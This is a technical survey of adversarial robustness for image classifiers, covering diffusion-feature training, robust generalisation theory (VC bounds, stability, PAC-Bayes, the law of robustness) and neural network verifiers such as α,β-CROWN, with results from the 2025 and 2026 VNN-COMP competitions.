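Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used a diffusion model's internal activations as well as the images it generates. To remove noise well, a diffusion model has to represent what an image contains in a way that is robust to noise. For each training image, they ran a frozen diffusion model on a slightly noisy copy and recorded the activations in a middle layer. They added a term to the training loss that trains the classifier's features for the attacked image to predict those activations. The finished classifier does not need the diffusion model, so it runs as fast as one trained without it.

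Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved at every amount of generated data:

| Generated images | Network | AutoAttack before | AutoAttack after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 71.3% | 72.0% |

The gain was largest without generated images, which suggests that the two techniques provide some of the same information. On ImageNet, the method added 0.7 to 2.1 points to networks that already used generated images. In one control, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of similar design that they had trained to classify noisy images. Robust accuracy with a million generated images fell to 62.6%, below the result without any alignment. Learning to generate images therefore seems to matter, since exposure to noise alone was not enough.

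They also found that generated images and diffusion features have opposite effects on how many directions in its feature space a classifier needs to keep 99% of its accuracy on unperturbed images. It needed 14 without either, 11 with generated images and 42 with diffusion features. Generated images may lower the number because they are easier to classify than real ones. If so, image quality may matter less to their success than assumed in the scaling laws.

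### Exponential misalignment

A 17-point gap to human performance on valid images remains. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute it to the enormous variety of images that a network assigns to a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all images that it classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence. If this set fills almost the whole space of images, any photograph of a dog will lie very close to some image in the set.

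To sample the set, they started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient ascent until the network was confident. They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, one of their measures is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

This measure equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, if the variation is equal in every direction. It was about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for an ordinary network's set. The name includes "exponential" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

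Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, though the most robust network's sets still had a dimension of about 250. Most samples looked like noise to a person, but a few from the lowest-dimensional sets of the most robust networks were recognisable as dogs, horses or deer.

The correlation is clear, but it supports the explanation less strongly than it appears to. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. In a fragile network, a tiny change is enough to produce 90% confidence, so the samples remain almost pure noise and their measured dimension is close to 3,072. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the search had to move from the noise, which is close to a measure of robustness itself. Robust networks are also typically only 60–70% confident about test images they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold excludes many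 ordinary photographs from their sets.

Salvatore and colleagues also give a geometric argument that does not depend on the sampling. In a simple model where the set is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072. But an attack with ε = 8/255 can move an image by a squared distance of at most 3. The model therefore gives the right direction of the effect but does not explain adversarial examples that close. A more direct test would be to train a network to have lower-dimensional sets and see whether it becomes robust. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.

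## Generalisation theory after the first bounds, 2019–2026

The first bounds on robust generalisation all supported robust empirical risk minimisation, which fixes a class of models, such as all networks with a given architecture, and chooses the model with the lowest robust error on the training set. Adversarial training is a practical approximation of this procedure. In 2019 three theorists proved that the procedure can fail however much data the learner has, even when the class contains a perfectly robust model.

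### When minimising robust training error fails

Their theorem is about the VC dimension. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points +1 or −1, some classifier in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Classifiers that output +1 to the right of some threshold on a line and −1 to the left have VC dimension 1, because none of them can label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable from a limited number of examples, whatever the data distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Minimising the training error is then enough to learn it.

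In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. A proper learner must output a classifier from the class itself.

The example uses 3m points, all labelled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the class is fragile at m of these points, meaning that it outputs −1 at a single input inside each of their perturbation sets and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same input. The class cannot shatter any two inputs, because if one classifier outputs −1 on both, no other classifier outputs −1 on either.

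Suppose the data consist of the 2m points where one classifier is robust. A learner with m examples sees at most half of them. It can find a classifier that is robust on all the examples, but that classifier is fragile at m other points, and the sample gives no information about which unseen points occur in the data. On average at least half of the fragile points do, so the average robust error is at least 25% even though the robust training error is zero. Combining such classes for every m produces a single class for which no sample size is enough.

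An improper learner, which may output a classifier outside the class, can solve this example by taking a majority vote of any three of these classifiers. The vote is always right because at most one of them answers −1 at any given point. Montasser and his co-authors proved that a similar method works for any class of finite VC dimension and any perturbation set. The learner runs robust minimisation on many small subsets of the data and combines the results into a vote that is robust on new inputs.

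The number of examples their guarantee required grew as v·v*, where v is the VC dimension and v* is the dual VC dimension, which comes from swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers. For linear classifiers v* is only proportional to v, but for some other classes it reaches 2^(v+1) − 1, which is about two million when v = 20.

The construction is contrived and does not show that classes of neural networks behave this way. It does resemble results on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training produces a network that is robust around nearly every training image but fragile around half of unseen images.

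### Which problems are learnable

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and a single example is enough to choose between them. This holds even if the class contains every possible classifier. The right measure of difficulty must therefore depend on the perturbation set as well as the class.

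*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives such a measure and identifies another weakness of adversarial training. A learner is local if it can use the perturbation sets of its training examples but not those of other inputs. Suppose the data contain many pairs of points, one labelled +1 and the other −1, with a third point between them. In each pair, the attacker can reach the middle point from only one side. A learner that can use every perturbation set labels the middle point to match that side, and needs no training data. A local learner has to guess the middle point's label for every pair it has not seen. Adversarial training is local, but randomised smoothing is not, because it uses an input's perturbation set at prediction time, when it classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote.

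Their measure is a dimension defined on a graph. Each vertex is a dataset of n examples that some classifier in the class fits robustly. An edge joins two datasets that differ in one example if the two versions of that example have opposite labels and the attacker can turn both into the same input z. A learner that receives z has to choose one of the labels, which gives the edge a direction, and it errs on the other dataset. The dimension is the largest n for which the graph has a finite part where, however the edges are directed, the learner errs on at least a third of the examples in some dataset.

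A problem is robustly learnable exactly when this dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed is proportional to it, up to logarithmic factors. The dimension can be hard to compute because, as *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) points out, the graph may be infinite. The 2022 paper conjectured that the dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension. If so, the number of examples needed would not be exponential in the VC dimension.

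### No extra data in the worst case

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proved the conjecture. The learner uses bagging, a technique from the 1990s. It draws many random samples from the training set, runs robust minimisation on each, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. If some classifier in the class has no robust error, the vote's robust error after n examples is on the order of v/n, the same as in ordinary learning.

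A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gave a shorter proof and extended the match to problems where no classifier in the class is perfect. Its learner trains a classifier on every subset of the n training examples and takes a vote. The proof estimates the learner's error on new data by leaving out each example in turn and counting the q left-out examples on which an attacker can fool the vote trained on the rest. It then fixes one successful perturbation for each of these q examples.

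1. At least half of the subsets without example i get its perturbation wrong. Those are at least a quarter of all subsets.
2. Averaging over the q examples, at least one subset in 16 must be wrong on q/5 or more of the perturbations.
3. A class of VC dimension v can produce only about (eq/v)^v different patterns of errors on q inputs. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from a large share of those subsets.
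4. A subset that contains example i is never wrong on its perturbation, because robust minimisation has fitted it. All the subsets with that pattern must omit the same q/5 examples, and only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.

The share in step 3 shrinks polynomially as q grows, while the fraction in step 4 shrinks exponentially, so q cannot be large. The exact calculation gives q ≤ 60v.

This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust learning can need about √d times as much data as ordinary learning when there are d input features, because their proof concerns a distribution on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. The VC guarantee covers every distribution, and for linear classifiers it requires a number of examples proportional to d, whether or not there is an attacker.

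This saving in data requires more computation. Montasser's learner runs robust minimisation about v* times, and he proved that any learner relying on such runs needs that many for some classes, even with unlimited data. Ordinary learning needs only three runs and a vote. For neural networks, each run would be a full adversarial training, which in practice finds neither the exact worst perturbations nor the exact minimum. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes of adversarially trained networks show less robust overfitting. Their theorem is a reason to run this test, but it can't be used to predict the result, because the VC dimension v of a network is usually at least as large as its number of weights. With the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, an error bound of 60v/n is below 1 only if v is at most 833.

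### Algorithmic stability

VC theory treats the learner as a search for the minimum, without considering how training gets there. Algorithmic stability instead analyses the training procedure by comparing the parameters it produces on two datasets that differ in a single example. If the parameters are always close, no single example has much influence, and the average loss on new data must be close to the loss on the training data.

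Consider stochastic gradient descent with step size α, run for T steps on one example at a time. Assume that the loss is convex and smooth in the parameters, and that it never changes faster than L times the change in the parameters. When both runs process the same example, a step of suitable size never moves them further apart. They separate only when they reach the example that differs, which happens on one step in n on average, and that step adds at most 2αL to the distance. The expected generalisation gap is therefore at most

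2L²αT/n

which vanishes as the dataset grows.

This argument fails once the attacker maximises the loss, because two nearly identical models can have very different worst perturbations. In the earlier example, the loss is θδ with δ equal to 1 or −1, so the worst case is |θ|. If one run has reached θ = 0.01 and the other −0.01, their gradients are 1 and −1, and a step of size 0.1 takes them to −0.09 and 0.09. Both runs processed the same example, but the distance between them grew from 0.02 to 0.18.

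Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021), applied a known result for losses with such kinks. The distance between the runs is at most of the order of

Lα√T + LαT/n

and the first term does not depend on n. They also constructed a smooth ordinary loss for which adversarial training really is this unstable once T exceeds n, so the term isn't just a weakness of the proof. One could make both terms small by taking n² steps of size n^(−3/2), but for CIFAR-10 that would mean 50,000 passes through the data.

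This bound is the same for every ε, although at ε = 0 adversarial training is ordinary training and the problem should disappear. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, corrected this by measuring the size of the kink. Two allowed perturbations of an image are at most 2ε apart. If the gradient for the parameters changes at most Lₓ times as fast as the input, then switching from one worst perturbation to another changes the gradient by at most 2Lₓε. Each step can add that amount, times α, to the distance between the runs, so the gap is at most

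(2L·Lₓ·ε + 2L²/n)·αT

In the example above, Lₓ and ε are both 1, and the gradient does jump by 2. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derived bounds that also grow with ε and account for the data distribution.

### Does instability explain robust overfitting?

The formula agrees with several observations by Rice and colleagues and others. The gap can grow with training time and with ε, ordinary training does not have the extra term, and stopping early limits the gap. Xiao and colleagues also show theoretically that averaging the weights during training improves stability.

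However, the bound does not fit the timing of robust overfitting well. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust test error began to climb only after the first of two tenfold cuts in the learning rate, halfway through training. The bound depends on the sum of all the step sizes, and the last 100 of the 200 epochs increase that sum by only 5.5%. By this measure, nearly all the instability had built up before the overfitting became visible. The bound also requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

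The formula's ε term is supposed to explain robust overfitting, but it also fails to account for the most effective remedy, more data. The term stays the same however large n is, whereas in practice hundreds of thousands of extra photographs and millions of generated images greatly reduced the overfitting. This does not refute the theory, because an upper bound can be too pessimistic and still hold.

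A better test is to remove the kinks, where the gradient jumps, and see whether the overfitting goes away. Xing and colleagues added small random noise to the weights and images during training, which makes a run unlikely to land exactly on a kink, and reported better generalisation in deep networks. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) replaced the loss with a smoothed version, its Moreau envelope, and reduced robust overfitting. Both results support the stability account, although noise and smoothing are also regularisers and could help for other reasons.

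*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* proposes a more specific cause, the sign function in PGD. If a pixel's gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the model can flip its sign and move the pixel a full step in the opposite direction. This explanation is easier to test than the general one, because one can train with an attack that does not use the sign function.

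### PAC-Bayes bounds

A third approach asks how precisely the training data had to fix the weights. PAC-Bayes theory compares two probability distributions over weights: a prior P, chosen before seeing the data, and a posterior Q, chosen after training. A common choice for Q is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. For any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − τ, every Q satisfies

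true risk ≤ training risk + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/τ)) / (2n) )

where both risks are averages over weights drawn from Q. The loss can be the worst case under attack, so at this stage robustness costs nothing extra. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same spread s in every direction, the divergence KL(Q‖P) is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²), where w₀ and w are their centres. The bound is small if training did not move the weights far, compared with the amount of random noise they can tolerate while staying robust.

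With 50,000 images and τ = 0.01, the square root is below 0.1 only if the divergence is below about 990, which is hard to achieve for a network with millions of weights.

The formula covers a network with random weights. A bound for the trained network also needs a limit on how much weight noise can change its outputs, which usually involves the product of the layers' spectral norms. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) derived such bounds, with extra terms for the attack, for several gradient-based attacks and used them to justify limiting the spectral norms during training. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) removed the extra assumptions and obtained a bound that closely matches the one for ordinary training.

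The main reason is that if weight noise changes the output by at most some amount at every point of the perturbation set, it changes the worst output over that set by at most the same amount. The attacker only increases the norm of the inputs slightly. Xiao, Sun and Luo concluded that the extra terms in earlier bounds came from how those bounds were derived and do not explain poor robust generalisation. But a bound that has almost the same form with and without an attacker cannot by itself explain why the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 is so much larger with one. Any explanation has to come from quantities in the bound that differ between standard and adversarial training, such as margins and weight norms.

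*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) made the problem easier by bounding an average over perturbations instead of the worst case. Its bounds apply to majority votes, and a learner can minimise them directly. However, a model with low average risk can still fail against an attacker who finds a rare bad perturbation.

### The law of robustness

All these bounds ask whether a model that fits the training data will be robust on new data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit noisy data smoothly at all. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. For n examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, their law is roughly

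L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but L is then at least of order √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters.

The law depends on three assumptions. First, the labels contain noise, and the model's training error is below the noise level. Second, the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, which have bounded size. Third, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function is close to its average on most of them. For a function with Lipschitz constant L on d-dimensional inputs, the probability that it differs from its average by more than t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Inputs drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

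In outline, the proof starts from the fact that, to fit the noise, a function has to deviate from its average in the right direction at a constant fraction of n independent points. For one fixed smooth function, isoperimetry makes the probability of this about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

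For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, which is the same order of magnitude as the 267 million parameters of WRN-70-16, the network that long led the leaderboard. But photographs do not fill all 3,072 dimensions, and the relevant d may be the much smaller number of directions in which they really vary. If that number were 10, as in Salvatore and colleagues' estimate for one class, the law would require only half a million parameters. With a 300-fold uncertainty, the law gives little guidance on how large an image classifier should be. The size it gives is also necessary but not sufficient, since an ordinarily trained network of that size is not robust.

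The lower bound on L depends largely on the assumption of isoperimetry. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that holds for any bounded data distribution but only requires L to be of the order of n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this version barely constrains L.

Bubeck and Sellke had called the link between their law and robust generalisation a "fantastic" open problem, and More and colleagues set out to supply it. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, R the ordinary squared error on the training set, and ρ the attacker's radius. They show that the robust generalisation gap is at least

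σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

No model can have an error below σ² on new data, but a smooth model that fits the training labels also has a low error on perturbed training inputs. The bound on L keeps the order n^(1/d) for the whole class of models, and it also depends on ρ when the class is restricted to models with low error.

The link holds, but it does not explain the gap that adversarial training produces. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.09 and Lρ = 0.1, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.09 on the gap, compared with 0.16 without an attacker. The bound describes ordinary overfitting to noisy labels and gets weaker as the attack gets stronger, whereas on CIFAR-10 the gap appears mainly under attack.

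### Classifiers and the cost of a robust boundary

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant. The scores behind it do have one, but multiplying all the scores by ten changes it without changing a single answer. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. They proved that a classifier with p parameters that fits noisy labels too well has a stability of at most the order of

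√(p/(nd))

as long as d is large and p is at least n. Again, about n parameters force the boundary close to typical inputs, and keeping it at a constant distance takes about nd. This version assumes isoperimetry and a finite class of classifiers, with p standing for the logarithm of its size. For infinite classes they use a related measure based on the scores. An average distance is also weaker than robust accuracy, because a few inputs very far from the boundary can make up for many that are close to it.

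In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable and stability rose with test accuracy, while measures based on weight norms gave little information.

The law of robustness concerns fitting the training set, but robustness on new inputs may require a far larger network. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied two classes whose inputs are well separated, so that a perfectly robust classifier exists. A ReLU network of moderate size can be robust on every training example. For some such problems, however, a network needs a size exponential in the input dimension d to be robust on new data, even though a linear classifier separates the unperturbed classes. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, a size exponential in k is enough and, in the worst case, necessary.

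This limits the argument from distances between classes. Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but a network of feasible size may not be able to represent it. The limit is a worst-case result, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble the hard examples. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proved a more hopeful result. If the classes are well separated and the data are of good quality, infinitely many large networks fit the adversarial training set almost perfectly and still generalise robustly. The size they need depends on how smooth the function they have to learn is. Neither theorem establishes which kind of network adversarial training finds.

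### Do the bounds predict anything?

A numerically useless bound can still identify a quantity that predicts the generalisation gap, for instance if networks with smaller weight norms reliably had smaller gaps. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing measures based on margins, smoothness and flatness (how little the loss rises when the weights change) with the actual robust generalisation gap in more than 1,300 CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. They checked the results on over 100 models from RobustBench.

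No measure worked in every setting, and many correlations changed with the training method. Flatness was a poor predictor, and sharper solutions sometimes had smaller gaps. This counts against the simplest reading of the PAC-Bayes bounds, in which tolerance to weight noise should accompany good generalisation. The most consistent measure was the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, which none of the main bounds singles out. The study is correlational, so it does not show that reducing this gradient would close the gap.

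A similar problem had already appeared in ordinary training. Von Berg and colleagues cite a test of more than forty measures in which many norm-based ones correlated negatively with generalisation, while the distance to the decision boundary was among the few that predicted it well. Earlier bounds often exceed 100% error for large networks, and von Berg and colleagues leave open whether their own does too.

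A guarantee for a single trained network does not require any of this theory. Suppose a verifier proves that the network classifies 60% of 10,000 test images correctly and cannot be fooled on them, and that none of the 10,000 were used in training. A standard inequality for averages then gives 99% confidence that the network's robust accuracy on new images from the same source is at least 58.5%. The 1.5-point margin does not depend on the network's size, weights or training, but the method needs a verifier that can handle the network.

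## Verifying larger networks, 2018–2026

The first neural network verifiers either gave loose bounds or were slow. The best verifiers since then split each problem into cases, as exact solvers do, and use a GPU to quickly compute bounds for many cases at once.

### Carrying lines back through the network

The quick bound comes from CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Let y be the amount by which a wrong logit exceeds the correct one. If y is negative for every allowed perturbation, the attacker cannot reach that wrong class. CROWN finds an upper bound on y as follows:

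1. Write y as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace the output of each unstable ReLU with a straight line in its input z. If its weight in the sum is positive, use a line above the ReLU, u(z − l)/(u − l). If its weight is negative, use a line below the ReLU, αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1.
3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, and repeat until only the image x is left.

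The result is a bound y ≤ a·x + c. As with a linear classifier, the largest value of the right-hand side is a·x₀ + ε‖a‖₁ + c, where x₀ is the unaltered image. The lines depend on the bounds l and u on each hidden ReLU's input, so the verifier first computes these bounds by running the same procedure from that input.

In the earlier two-ReLU example, write r₁ for ReLU(x) and r₂ for ReLU(x + 0.5), so that y = r₁ − r₂ with x between −1 and 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 0.1. Here r₁ has a positive weight and takes the upper line, while r₂ has a negative weight and takes the lower one:

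y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x + 0.5)

The largest value of the right-hand side is

|0.5 − α| + 0.5 − 0.5α

Wong and Kolter's method gives each ReLU's two lines the same slope, so α is 0.75 and the bound is 0.375, as before. CROWN allows the two slopes to differ. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0 or 1 for each ReLU, choosing the line that leaves less area between itself and the ReLU. The perturbations they could prove harmless were up to 26% larger than with an earlier method that used equal slopes. Bounding a network with more than 10,000 units took about a minute on one processor core.

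CROWN also works for smooth activation functions. For example, where a sigmoid curves downwards, a tangent lies above it and a segment joining two of its points lies below it, so the verifier can use the tangent as an upper bound and the segment as a lower bound.

### Optimising the slopes

The area rule is only a rule of thumb. For r₂ it picks α = 1, which gives a bound of 0.5, worse than with equal slopes. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treated every α as an adjustable parameter and tightened the bound by gradient steps, a method now called α-CROWN. In the example, these steps lower α from 1 to 0.5. The verifier can stop at any step because the bound is valid throughout.

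The result is 0.25, the same as the linear program's bound. The best α always matches the linear program if both use the same l and u. In a deeper network α-CROWN can give a tighter bound, because the slopes in early layers affect l and u in later ones, and so the size of the later triangles. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes and these bounds together, while the usual linear program takes l and u as fixed. Computing every l and u with its own linear program would be at least as tight as α-CROWN, but would require two programs for each ReLU.

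α-CROWN consists of the same matrix operations as ordinary training, so it runs well on a GPU and can bound many cases at once. Combined with branch and bound, it was about 30 times as fast as a basic verifier that solved a linear program for each case, and up to three times as fast as the best verifiers of the time.

### Making the bound respect a split

A bound of 0.25 does not prove that y ≤ 0.1, so the verifier has to split. As before, splitting on r₁ (the sign of x) completes the proof.

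Splitting on r₂ is harder, and it exposes a weakness in plain bound propagation. If x + 0.5 ≥ 0, r₂ equals x + 0.5 and the bound becomes

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x + 0.5) = −x/2

This has a maximum of 0.5 at x = −1, but x = −1 is outside this case. The method changed the line for r₂ but dropped the condition that justified the change.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, restored the condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for building a constraint into the quantity one is optimising. They add β(x + 0.5), where β is any number that is not negative. Since x + 0.5 is never negative in this case, the sum is still an upper bound on y:

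y ≤ −x/2 + β(x + 0.5)

With β = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.25 for every x. Applying the same method to the input of r₁ gives x ≥ −0.5, so r₁ has a tighter upper line, (2/3)(x + 0.5). The bound is then −(x + 0.5)/3 + β(x + 0.5), which is 0 when β = 1/3. In the other case, where r₂ is off, the method gives x ≤ −0.5, so r₁ is also off and y = 0.

The verifier can apply a condition on a single input by shortening that input's interval, but it cannot do this when a condition ties several inputs together. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and suppose a split has established that x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Without this condition, 2x₂ − x₁ can be as large as 3. Adding β(x₁ − x₂) with β = 1 leaves x₂, which is at most 1.

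The multipliers also help with impossible cases. No x turns r₁ on and r₂ off, but a verifier that splits on both must still bound y in that case. Plain bound propagation gives y ≤ x, which can reach 1, so the verifier would never finish the case, even with no ReLU left to split. Xu and colleagues used a linear-program solver to detect such contradictions. With β-CROWN, the verifier can subtract x + 0.5, which is negative when r₂ is off, from the upper bound and get y ≤ −0.5.

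The method optimises each β by gradient steps along with the slopes, so it stays fast on a GPU. Combined with branch and bound, it was up to a thousand times as fast as verifiers based on linear programming. Which ReLU to split also matters, as the example shows. In one strategy, Wang and colleagues shortlisted a few promising ReLUs, computed quick bounds for the cases each would create, and split on the one that helped most.

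### The convex relaxation barrier

Before any split, the best bound in the example was 0.25, although the true maximum is 0. Better slopes or a better solver cannot reduce it. At x = −0.5 the true value of r₁ is 0, but its triangle relaxation includes values up to 0.25. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of r₁, so every method that relaxes each ReLU separately must include the point x = −0.5, r₁ = 0.25. At that x, r₂ can be 0, so r₁ − r₂ can be 0.25.

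In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues showed that many published methods, including Wong and Kolter's and CROWN, approximate the same relaxed problem. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the upper bound given by PGD attacks. This was a strong reason to change the relaxation itself rather than keep refining solvers for it.

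Splitting tightens the relaxation by shrinking the range of each ReLU's input, and therefore its triangle. Relaxing several ReLUs together can also tighten it. In the example, x is always less than x + 0.5, so r₁ can never exceed r₂. The two triangles don't capture this because each describes only one ReLU. Adding the inequality r₁ ≤ r₂ gives y ≤ 0 without any split.

An inequality like this is called a cutting plane. It holds for all values the network can actually produce but excludes some that the relaxation allows. Useful cutting planes are hard to find because there are so many groups of ReLUs to consider. In Tjeng and colleagues' tests, a PGD-trained MNIST network had an average of 546 unstable ReLUs, which form about 149,000 pairs and far more larger groups.

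Two later methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, add cutting planes to bound propagation. GCP-CROWN gives each plane a multiplier like β, so the bound still requires only fast matrix operations. BICCOS derives planes from cases that branch and bound has already ruled out. For example, if the verifier has ruled out the case with r₁ on and r₂ off, then for the rest of the search it can require r₂ to be on whenever r₁ is on.

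The main verifier built on this work, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised slopes, split multipliers and cutting planes with branch and bound. For smaller networks it can also use the mixed-integer encoding, for which α-CROWN computes the bounds l and u.

### The 2025 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2025 networks included image classifiers, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, malware detectors and parts of database systems. All teams used cloud computers of equal cost.

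A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for leaving a task undecided, and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing that a property holds is therefore worthwhile only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers scaled the points so that the best verifier on each set of tasks scored 100. The main track had 16 sets, for a maximum of 1,600:

| Verifier | Score | Tasks solved | Wrong answers |
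|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 |

NNV ranked above nnenum despite solving fewer tasks, because every set counted equally whatever its size.

Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound, but the tools still differ. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records why a combination of choices failed to avoid repeating it. PyRAT and CORA propagate zonotopes, symmetrical many-sided shapes that preserve some of the links between units.

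Unlike sound verifiers, SobolBox samples a network's outputs to look for their extremes, and reports that a property holds if the extremes it finds satisfy that property. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

### The 2026 competition and an AI-written verifier

The July 2026 edition had 24 sets in the main track, with 3,373 tasks. α,β-CROWN won again, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). These were the top six of 13 verifiers:

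| Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |

A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines most of the established techniques, including optimised slopes, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. It gave no wrong answers and solved only 56 fewer tasks than α,β-CROWN, which several research groups had developed over many years. It also came second in the extended track, which contains benchmark sets that fewer than half of the teams voted to include in the main track.

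Another newcomer, SuperSimple, gives a rough measure of how much branch and bound adds, because it leaves that step out. It runs a PGD attack to look for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. On a set of malware classifiers it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN could prove. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks it proved only 54 of 139, while α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186 tasks.

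### Larger networks, narrow properties

α,β-CROWN left 208 of the 3,373 tasks undecided, and all but eight of these involved image classifiers. The hardest set for it was one of two small vision transformers, where it left 77 of 200 tasks undecided. These networks have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. They classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the perturbations are limited to ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual size. The softmax and the products inside a transformer's attention layers are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

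The convolutional networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Given 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 tasks and 88.5% of the Tiny-ImageNet tasks. The benchmark designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could already certify, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary test images. They also used networks trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes verification easier.

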